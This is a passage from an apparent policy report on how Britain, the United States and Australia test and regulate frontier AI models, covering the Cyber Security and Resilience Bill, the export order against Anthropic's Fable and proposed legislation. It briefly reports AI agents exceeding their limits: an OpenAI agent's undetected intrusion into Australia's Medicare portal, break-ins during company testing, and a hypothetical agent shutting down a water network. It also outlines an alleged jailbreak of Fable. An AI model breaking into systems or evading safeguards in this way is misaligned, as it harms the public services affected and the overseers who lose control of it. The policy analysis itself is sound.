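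Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause much more broadly. On this reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their own models and sanction those that did not comply. The bill would cover a developer as a critical supplier, a company on which an essential service depends. If an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, or a product built on an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download), both the model and its developer could be covered.

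These accounts differ more in emphasis than in substance. The government described its intentions, and Smith described how much discretion the wording would leave to ministers. Because the detail is left to secondary legislation, the powers could turn out narrow or wide. Suppose an agent built on an American model shuts down part of a British water company's network. Narrow rules might require the water company to report the incident and the developer to answer questions. Under wide rules, officials could test the model themselves and order the developer to run further tests.

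Even Smith's version would give Britain only some of the powers a regulator of frontier models might have. It covers access to models, required tests and penalties, but Smith does not describe a power to forbid a release. The clause also applies only once a model is connected to an essential service, so it would mostly take effect after release. It would probably not have covered Mythos 5.1, which only American organisations could use in September. Ministers might try to reach a new model if its developer already supplies an older one to an essential service, but whether they could would depend on how they wrote the rules. The clause may be harder to use for open-weight models, because the developer may have no contract with the British company, have no business in Britain, and not know that anyone there is using its model.

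Cyber security companies had some reservations. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the success of mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered, what counted as "frontier" and how the law defined an incident. She added that a duty to report is of little use if nobody notices the incident, and cited an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, which took months to detect and disclose. Richard Wainwright of Okta wanted the government to consider requiring kill switches, which would let an operator shut down an agent that had gone wrong. A hospital or power company could use one to stop an agent that was already running, which neither AISI's tests nor a legal power over releases could do.

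The clause had not become law by early December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and made its own changes, which the Lords were due to take up on 7 December, according to Business Quarter.

### Scrutiny, dependence and delayed releases

Smith objected to the way the government introduced the clause. Ministers tabled it at the last stage at which either House could make substantial amendments, and Smith expected a single Monday in late October to be the only real chance to examine it. The bill did return to the Commons four weeks later, but debates on another House's amendments are usually short and are a poor substitute for a committee that can take evidence. Parliament will also consider the secondary legislation, but it will not be able to rewrite it. Smith also wrote that the clause would let the British state regulate AI for the first time, but Parliament had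 already granted powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The complaint about scrutiny is still fair, because a law that may require foreign companies to open their models is a large step to take by a late amendment to a bill about something else.

Smith's other objection is that Britain depends too heavily on American and Chinese models to risk driving them away. Britain has no British-owned developer of general-purpose frontier models, so it needs foreign models for defence as well as commerce. In the week of Smith's article, researchers using OpenAI's tools found a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, by the estimate Smith gives. A country that received such tools late would be slower to fix flaws in its own software.

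Smith cited a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank, as evidence that regulation already causes delays. Using releases in the United States as the baseline, GovAI found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. If the EU's heavier regulation explains the whole difference, it holds up about four more releases in every hundred than Britain's does, which is a rough upper estimate of its additional effect. This could matter a great deal to a security team waiting for one of those four. The figures are percentages of releases, so they do not show how long British or European users had to wait.

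Smith attributed the British delays to "regulatory friction", but comparing release dates cannot establish the cause. Britain had no law on frontier models, so a duty to submit them for testing cannot explain its 7%. Data protection law, online safety law and commercial decisions to launch at home first may explain some of it. American policy is another possible cause. Mythos 5.1 was available in the United States but not in Britain, although no British rule had prevented its release there.

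### The ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

On 14 September, five days after the first reports about Mythos 5.1, the Joint Committee on Human Rights published its call for new AI legislation. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the committee wanted an oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain. Covering model developers as well as the businesses that use their models would address the committee's complaint that developers can pass liability down the chain.

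The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee followed on 18 November with *Guardrails for growth*. The committee praised AISI's work as "invaluable" and called on the government to protect and strengthen it, but found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI and identified ten gaps. Seven of its eleven members are Labour MPs, so its criticism of a Labour government's voluntary system carries more weight than a routine complaint from the opposition would.

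Several of them concern what public bodies can find out. The government has no statutory power to obtain models, and nobody independently verifies what developers claim about safety. Developers do not have to produce evidence that a model is safe before they release it, or report incidents afterwards. Whistleblowers, who might reveal what a company has left out, have too little protection. AISI can find out some of this through voluntary agreements, but in September one government's request was enough to reduce its access.

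A test shortly before release also comes too late for risks that arise while a developer is training a model or using it inside the company, which is known as internal deployment. The summer's break-ins, for example, happened while the companies were still running their own tests. The committee wants controls on training and internal deployment, as well as enforceable containment.

The committee also found that Britain lacks a power to restrict or halt deployment. If AISI had found a serious flaw in Mythos 5.1, such a power could have kept the model out of British services until Anthropic fixed the flaw, though it could not have kept the model from American organisations.

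The first of the committee's ten gaps is the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Without one, a minister with the power to stop a model would have to decide case by case whether, for example, a model that helps a skilled attacker work twice as fast is too dangerous to sell, and the developer could challenge the decision as arbitrary. The 2023 founding paper avoided this problem by ruling out pass/fail tests. The committee says that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide what risk is acceptable. It treats the release of open-weight models separately because a developer cannot take them back. Any power to stop such models would have to be used before release. The last gap is in liability and redress, which matter after harm has occurred.

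To fill the gaps, the committee suggests that Britain may need five approaches together: targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and a convention on AI safety with other countries. The duty to prevent harm would be the largest change. Targeted laws require Parliament to identify each danger and write a rule against it, while a general duty makes developers responsible for finding the dangers. This suits a fast-moving technology but leaves companies less certain what the law requires.

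The committee's title reflects an economic argument that directly opposes Smith's. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade, worth up to £38 billion in extra output annually. The committee argues that businesses and the public will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. This is plausible, but the OECD figures do not measure how much of AI's potential contribution depends on regulation. GovAI's figures measure delay but not its cost. Neither side has quantified the trade-off between trust and speed.

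### Whether the tester should also be the regulator

Parliament could give legal powers to AISI itself or to a separate regulator that uses AISI's findings. In 2024 Peter Kyle planned to put the institute at arm's length from ministers and make the companies' testing agreements binding. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a dedicated regulator.

Those who would keep testing and regulation separate can argue that companies are more open with a body that cannot punish them. An engineer who thinks a safeguard is weak may be willing to tell a visiting tester, but may call a lawyer first if the tester can also impose a fine. Separation also protects the findings, because if AISI had approved a model that later caused harm, its staff would have a reason to play down new evidence against their decision. And it keeps scarce specialists on technical work. AISI has more than 100 of them,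 by Narayan's count, and licensing decisions, appeals and enforcement would take up much of their time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, although they mean other new tasks, such as funding research or running AI projects across the public sector.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also see an international advantage in AISI's present position. Because it belongs to neither AI superpower, they argue, it could act as an honest broker on technical questions such as how to verify a company's claims about its systems. Other governments might be warier of a British regulator whose decisions affected their companies. For critical infrastructure, they also propose that AISI help set the requirements for firms that evaluate models, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. This would give buyers better information about evaluators,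 but nobody would gain the power to stop a model.

The main argument for combining the roles is that there may be little time to act on a test result. AISI had less than a week with one of Anthropic's models in 2025. If it found something alarming on the fourth day of such a test, a separate regulator might have only a day or two to understand the result, hear the developer's reply and reach a decision. The regulator would need its own technical staff, recruited from the same small pool as AISI and the companies. A developer unhappy with the outcome could also exploit the division between the two bodies, for instance by telling the regulator that AISI had tested an outdated version. The two bodies could also blame each other if a model caused serious harm.

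The argument from openness is also weaker than it was before September. AISI lost access because the American government asked for a delay, even though AISI had none of a regulator's powers. Separating AISI from the regulator would not reassure a company for long if AISI passed on everything it learned. AISI already shares its understanding of the risks with the security agencies, and a developer's lawyers would probably assume that any finding could reach an official with the power to act on it. But if AISI kept its findings confidential to preserve goodwill, the regulator would lack the evidence it needed.

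A workable compromise would be to give a regulator the right to demand a model and hold back its release, and have AISI carry out the tests on its behalf. The law could set deadlines, state which findings AISI must pass on, and keep the rest of its research confidential. Developers would probably be less candid in these required tests than they are now. But AISI could continue its voluntary research alongside them, and the regulator could act on a dangerous result even if the developer disagreed with AISI about it. The two bodies would still duplicate staff, which is the best reason for ministers to consider a single body with separate teams instead.

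### Burnham's statement of 30 November

Burnham warned the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of Commons select committees, that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He said nations should agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He also had AISI publish its letter to him on the growing risks. The Prime Minister's Office's account of the session, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), mixes commitments, requests and diplomatic aims.

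| Measure | Who has to act | Effect on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Government and Parliament | Binding on organisations the final Act covers |
| Review whether the bill's rules should cover government services | Government | None |
| Spend another £500 million on testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils | Government | None directly |
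| Create a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham | Government | None directly |
| Publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting | AISI | A basis for discussion |
| Agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | G20 governments | None unless governments put it into force |
| Be transparent and responsible | AI companies | A request |
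| Accept AISI's help with independent evaluation | AI companies | An offer |

The firmest commitments concern Britain's own defences. Burnham spoke shortly after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He said AI tools appeared to have enabled it, although investigations were continuing. He ordered an inquiry into the attack and a rapid review of cyber defences in every department. The £500 million covers several purposes, and the statement includes no separate figure for AISI or for testing.

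Two of the four guardrails in Burnham's proposed compact roughly correspond to gaps that MPs had identified twelve days earlier. Developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check that developers were managing the risks. The MPs wanted British law to require these measures, while Burnham sought an international agreement. An agreement that included the United States could settle in advance when AISI would receive American models, and so solve the problem that arose in September, which no British statute could solve alone. But it would take longer to reach and would depend on an administration that had only recently changed its mind about AISI.

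Burnham used persuasion with the companies. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the session, and planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI. He asked the companies to be open and offered them AISI's expertise. The Prime Minister's Office did not announce a duty to submit models for testing, a power to stop a release or a date for the frontier AI bill that Labour had promised in 2024.

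## The United States: voluntary testing and an export order that stopped a release

The American testing centre has no more legal authority over developers than AISI has. Yet in June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that customers were already using, which Britain could not have done. The testing centre is part of the Commerce Department, but a different bureau of the department issued the order, under export law.

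### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

After Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the Commerce Department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST develops measurement methods and technical standards, most of which companies adopt by choice. NIST was a sensible place to work out how to test AI, but it does not license products and had no power over developers to give the institute.

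The institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described them as the first of their kind between the government and industry. They let the institute receive major new models from each company before and after public release, according to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024). They also provided for joint research on measuring models' capabilities and reducing their risks. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the agreements were memoranda of understanding, which have no legal force. The institute could not have sued OpenAI for releasing a model without showing it to the institute first.

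In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research on commercial AI. SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy, drew on the Commerce Department's announcement to report that the centre's duties included helping industry develop voluntary standards and making voluntary agreements with developers. The new name dropped "safety", as Britain's had four months earlier, but the centre still needed developers' consent to obtain models.

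CAISI signed further agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for pre-deployment evaluations and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Microsoft and xAI were not among the three companies that Narayan named to British MPs that July, so CAISI had agreements with some developers whose models AISI may not have seen.

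The centre was renamed again after Trump directed federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026) reported. By 12 October news agencies were calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its work changed much less than its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISSI also checks foreign systems for back doors. None of its listed duties involves enforcement, and one is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

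### Biden's reporting duty and the limits of presidential power

Days before Harris announced the institute, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's files, and the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry to meet the needs of national defence. The order gave the government the power to obtain documents, but not to obtain a model or block its release.

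Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The institute's agreements did not depend on the order, and the leading developers were still giving CAISI their models in May 2026. Voluntary access outlasted a legal duty, but that duty rested on an executive order, which a new president can cancel in a day, whereas repealing a statute takes an act of Congress.

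The question of whether the government could require testing returned in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos. The administration considered a review system that would give the government first access to such models. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) searched existing law for a way to make this review mandatory and found none that they thought would last. The Defense Production Act lets a president prioritise defence contracts, subsidise the production of critical goods, and gather information about the industrial base. Compulsory testing of a commercial AI model does not fit easily under any of these powers. They thought it would fit even less well under a law on emergency economic powers or the Communications Act of 1934.

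Ball and Frazier proposed two or three weeks of voluntary testing before a model's release. If CAISI found that the model put critical infrastructure at risk, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose director could draw on an emergency fund to help local governments and businesses find and fix their weaknesses. A bad test result could therefore lead to fixes even if the developer released the model anyway. But the fixes would have to be quick, and a rural hospital may need more than three weeks to replace old software.

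The two outside commentators also argued to developers who might hesitate that a voluntary framework was the one "most likely to keep a mandatory one off the table". Critics of testing institutes suspect governments of this motive, which the commentators openly presented as an advantage.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, adopted a voluntary approach. It gave officials 60 days to design a framework under which developers could offer the government access to a "covered frontier model" up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. Those partners receive the model before the public does, so public release could come more than 30 days after the government gets access.

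A rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Even 30 days would be generous compared with the few days AISI has sometimes had, but 30 is the maximum and there is no minimum.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models Trump's order covers, after consulting other officials and using classified tests of how well models perform in cyber operations. The order sets no figure for coverage, so a developer has to ask whether its model is covered, whereas under Biden's order it could work out from its own computing records whether the duty applied. Coverage depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that gave real help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking could fall outside the order.

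The order assigned no role to CAISI, the testing centre. It mentioned the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, only as one of the people the lead departments had to consult. CAISI could still test models under its own agreements, but an intelligence agency would decide which models mattered most.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section may be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had pushed for an order without licensing because he thought licensing would let the largest developers shape the rules to their advantage. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system anyway, because the order invoked no statute that would support one. In the NYU centre's view, a workable mandatory system would need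 a government benchmark that can detect when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, so the order had built part of such a system.

The disclaimer is also narrow, because it limits only what officials may read into section 3. It does not forbid anything that another law already allows, and section 5 expressly preserves departments' authority under existing law. The Commerce Department used some of that authority ten days later.

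### The export order of 12 June

Anthropic had by then launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of a more powerful model called Mythos 5. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Lutnick that placed both models under export controls. Anthropic now needed a licence to supply them to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the restriction covered the company's own foreign employees. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that failure to comply would bring financial and civil penalties.

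Anthropic could still serve American citizens and permanent residents under the letter. But the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the evidence. An administration official told Axios that another company had said it could jailbreak Mythos, or get around its safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. Sacks similarly said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had jailbroken Fable in a way that made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic would neither fix the flaw nor pull the model. He described the export order as a reluctant last resort.

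Anthropic said the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix any flaws. Anthropic said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It also said that the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards, and that nobody had found a method that worked broadly, though it conceded that somebody probably would one day.

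The public cannot settle this dispute, because neither the government nor the company that made the report published the demonstration. If Anthropic described the technique accurately, the order was disproportionate, since anyone could have done the same with a rival product. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing it that way, and a narrow jailbreak can be serious if it unlocks the one ability an attacker needs. CAISI could have helped by running the same technique on Fable and GPT-5.5 and publishing a count of what each model found. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary system that acted only after release.

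The official who spoke to Axios also said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. This differs from the reason Sacks gave, because a developer can repair a safeguard but cannot make federal agencies patch their computers.

Access to both models had returned by 1 July. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) dates the return of Fable 5 to 30 June, 18 days after the order. The model came back with tighter safeguards and passed more requests to weaker models, according to *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026). The government had therefore obtained a change to a safeguard as well as a delay, through private talks.

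### Where the power to block came from

The testing centre and the export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), both answer to the commerce secretary, but the sequence of events shows that the centre does not share BIS's power.

Anthropic voluntarily let government testers examine its safeguards before launch, and its agreement with the centre gave the centre no say over release. The alarming report then came from another company. The administration asked Anthropic to act, and Anthropic refused. The June order gave the administration no further way to act, because the order's framework was voluntary and officials had not yet designed it. Lutnick turned to BIS, which administers the Export Administration Regulations under a 2018 statute. Those regulations let BIS send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation.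 BIS had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Penalties under the export rules gave Anthropic a reason to comply.

The authority for Lutnick's letter came from the export statute and did not depend on the testing centre. Without that statute, he would have had only a request that Anthropic had already turned down.

Lutnick may have applied export law more broadly than it allows. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal framework plausible on its face, but noted that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Export controls would most plausibly cover the model's weights, the billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy, but a customer who types a question into Fable never receives them.

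Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* bases its main objection to the order on the definition of an export. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" the technology. BIS has said that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories use distillation to copy models, sending them huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. But the rules also exempt the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. The letter was also weak because one of the provisions it cited concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, while the order covered foreigners from every country.

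A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that using a model is not a release. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill suggests that existing law does not cover such use.

Even if the courts accepted Lutnick's reading, export law would be poorly suited to controlling dangerous models. It distinguishes users by nationality, but an American criminal can misuse a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. Fable became unavailable to Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A developer that verified nationality could have kept selling it to Americans without fixing the flaw. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available, so they give the government little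 control over an open-weight model once its developer has published it.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the letter, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. It had told the government about its plans and shown what the models could do. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

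Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The delay had lasted 12 days. No one reported an export order against OpenAI, which had done what the government asked. OpenAI may have agreed for its own reasons, since a short delay does a company less harm than a quarrel with Washington. But it had also just watched a competitor refuse a similar request and lose its best product.

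### Whether this amounts to licensing

De facto licensing means that developers need official approval to release a model even though no law requires it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) used the term on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, and its author had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the June order. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, made the most detailed case. He argued that the steps together created a licensing regime, though no single one did, because the export order was an implicit threat against every later model. He repeated the argument in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, so the two articles should count as one opinion.

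Agreement from the opposite end of politics is more persuasive. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, dislikes formal licensing of AI and compares it to the slow approval of medicines by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But he thought the June arrangement might be worse. An agency like the FDA has to give technical reasons, tied to specific risks, that a company can contest. Anthropic had no published standard to meet and had to negotiate in private.

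The administration says that the framework is voluntary, that section 3(c) should be read literally, and that it used export law once, against one company, over a particular danger. An official told Axios that Trump "does not want to hurt the industry". Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. This supports the claim that officials were not building a general system. But if those models were equally capable, it also makes it harder to explain on safety grounds why the government chose Anthropic. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company in a dispute over military uses of its models, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the export order.

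Whether "de facto licensing" is the right term depends on what happens when a developer refuses a request. In June, one developer refused and the government took its models off the market, while another agreed and waited for permission. The term accurately describes the position of the leading American developers during those few weeks. But two cases are weak evidence of a permanent system, and it would take another refusal to show whether the government would still respond the same way.

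Government testing gave developers less protection than a licence would. A licence normally protects its holder until somebody revokes it through a set procedure, but Anthropic lost its models even though it had put its safeguards through government tests. Londoño wrote that Anthropic claimed to have received assurances that the model was safe, but the company's statement mentions only the tests and their results. Londoño understandably mistook an evaluation for an approval. The government's testers never had the power to approve Fable, so their work could not protect it.

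The episode also harmed businesses around the world, which lost a tool without warning. RANE, a risk consultancy, argued that such interventions could slow American developers and help their Chinese rivals sell abroad. Rasser objected to how the government intervened. The United States had no standard process for evaluating a model's security risks and no proportionate remedy once somebody found a problem, so it fell back on emergency export controls and private pressure.

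### The unpublished framework and the centre's ties to the White House

The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask what was in it. In October Conner listed basic questions that were still unanswered, including which models it covered, who had seen it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question had become urgent for Britain in September, when the White House asked companies to withhold new models from AISI.

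It is reasonable to keep the cyber tests secret, since a developer could train a model to score low on a known benchmark, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the NSA. Secrecy is harder to defend for the rules on who decides, by when, and how a developer can object. Conner gave the example of a president who approves one political party as a "trusted partner" before an election and turns down the other. Nothing suggests this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it did under an unpublished framework.

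In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His AI task force went further on 9 October and demanded reports of security incidents. Biden's order also required companies to supply information, but it named the statute it relied on. Just Security's objection to permits applies here too, because a president's officials cannot create a binding duty by announcing one. A company that ignored the demand would risk the government's displeasure more than a fine, although after June that risk might be enough to make it comply.

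The White House was meanwhile becoming more involved in running the testing centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. Cairncross's office also made the September request about AISI.

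On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously. Critics feared that the White House might alter or bury findings to please the industry, while others thought the move could bring the centre more influence and money. Both outcomes are plausible. In Britain the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that AISI's findings did not lead to regulatory action. American testers who work closely with the people who decide about releases would not have that problem. But an official who has already promised a company a launch date would have a reason not to want unfavourable results put in writing.

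The centre was poorly placed to resist such pressure. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. NIST's head has been filling in.

The centre still publishes some work, although the Associated Press also reported that it had stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. NIST's news list includes a draft guide, issued under the CAISSI name, to measuring how much a model helps people carry out harmful tasks, with comments open until February 2027. It also includes guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. But the recent items on specific models that the centre tested on its own concern Chinese systems, so an American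 hospital choosing between American models would learn little from them.

### Proposals in Congress

Most of the proposed legislation responds to one of two weaknesses: the testing centre has no statutory basis, and the government had no standard for using the export power that stopped Fable's release.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has a bill to establish the centre in law. Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator, tried something similar in 2024 with the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have authorised the original institute to develop voluntary standards. Such a law would make it harder for a commerce secretary to close the centre or change its purpose, and would strengthen its claim to a budget, but it would not by itself oblige developers to hand over their models. Even if Congress had passed one before June 2026, Lutnick would still have needed the export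 rules to stop Fable.

Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Days before the export letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. The company's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, is more cautious. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would need no licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would reword the section on state laws.

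Under that draft, the evidence Anthropic described would almost certainly not have been enough for the government to stop Fable, and customers would not have lost the model for 18 days. But the standard might also protect a model that should be stopped. If testers found that a model made a skilled attacker several times faster at breaking into power companies, the harm could be very large even if lawyers couldn't prove it was imminent, and the model would stay on sale while they argued.

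Amodei's plan of November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would give the government more power. Developers would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Intervening during training addresses dangers that arise before release, which neither the June order nor the export letter was designed to do. Conner wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. He describes two bills introduced in the summer, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at some of this.

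| Proposal | What the government or evaluators could learn | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Put the testing centre into law (Obernolte; Cantwell in 2024) | What developers agree to show, unless Congress adds a duty | Nothing, unless Congress adds a power |
| Remote Access Security Act | Nothing new | Remote use of controlled technology by foreigners |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The findings of evaluators, who need no licence | A model, if a court accepts that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
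| Amodei's November plan | Results of required risk assessments and outside tests, and what evaluators see inside laboratories | Risky training |
| Conner's proposal | What new requirements for frontier developers bring out | A model, temporarily and subject to review |

The Remote Access Security Act would be the simplest of these to apply, because it extends a power that BIS already uses. It would also remove the best legal argument against the June letter without requiring anyone to test a model first. Of the others, Amodei's plan comes closest to combining technical capacity with legal authority, because evaluators would know enough about a training run to tell the government when to use its power.

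Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He has a point that Anthropic can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a small competitor can, and that companies rarely propose rules they expect to hurt them. But Anthropic is the only American developer known to have lost a released model to a government order, so it also has practical reasons to want the next order to come with a standard and a judge.

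## Australia, India, Japan and South Korea: four legal positions for a testing institute

South Korea's AI Basic Act provides for a safety institute and lists its tasks, much like the law Jay Obernolte has proposed for the American testing centre. The institutes in Australia, India and Japan began without such a law, and none of the four institutes can make a developer hand over a model. Australia's government dropped a plan for binding rules and set up an institute, then returned to binding rules after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website.

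### Australia's guardrails and its institute

In September 2024 Ed Husic, then Australia's industry minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for general-purpose models and for AI in high-risk settings. They would have required developers to test their systems, keep records and show that they complied, among other duties. The proposal was still under consideration in July 2025, when the Therapeutic Goods Administration's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) suggested that economy-wide guardrails might help where health law had gaps. But the National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 relied on existing law instead of adopting the guardrails. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), promised new "targeted laws where needed".

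The Australian government had announced the AI Safety Institute a week before the plan. Ministers presented it as part of an approach based on existing law. Australian Manufacturing's *Australia launches nat'l AI Safety Institute to guard against emerging risks* reported the government's view that consumer, online safety and competition laws already provided a foundation. The institute would advise on where those laws might need updating.

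Internal briefings tie the institute more closely to the decision on regulation. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources later released some of them under freedom of information law as *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026). In a submission dated 24 November 2025, officials told ministers that the plan would set out the government's position on regulating AI, and that the institute was "a key element of Australia's regulatory approach to AI". The submission does not show that the institute caused ministers to drop the guardrails. The department blacked out much of it, mostly under an exemption for internal deliberations, so the public cannot tell whether ministers weighed the institute against the guardrails.

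The announcement also overstated what the institute could do. Information Age's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* reported that it would "ensure AI companies comply with Australian laws", and Australian Manufacturing reported the same promise. But the plan attached to the previous day's submission gave the institute only the tasks of monitoring, testing and sharing information. A briefing from February 2026 stated that the institute "is not a compliance or enforcement body, has no statutory powers". Ministers may have meant that it would help regulators ensure compliance. As reported, though, the promise attributes a regulator's job to a testing body more clearly than Narayan's remark about "voluntary requirements" did in Britain.

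The institute is a branch within a division of the industry department. It received A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, followed by A$7.9 million a year. The initial funding averages about A$7.5 million a year, roughly half of what the American centre gets. One of the institute's four teams tests models, and another tracks whether regulators and agencies act on the risks it raises with them. This tracking partly addresses the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint about AISI. The Australian institute could not overrule a regulator that ignored its warning, but the regulator would at least have to explain itself to colleagues.

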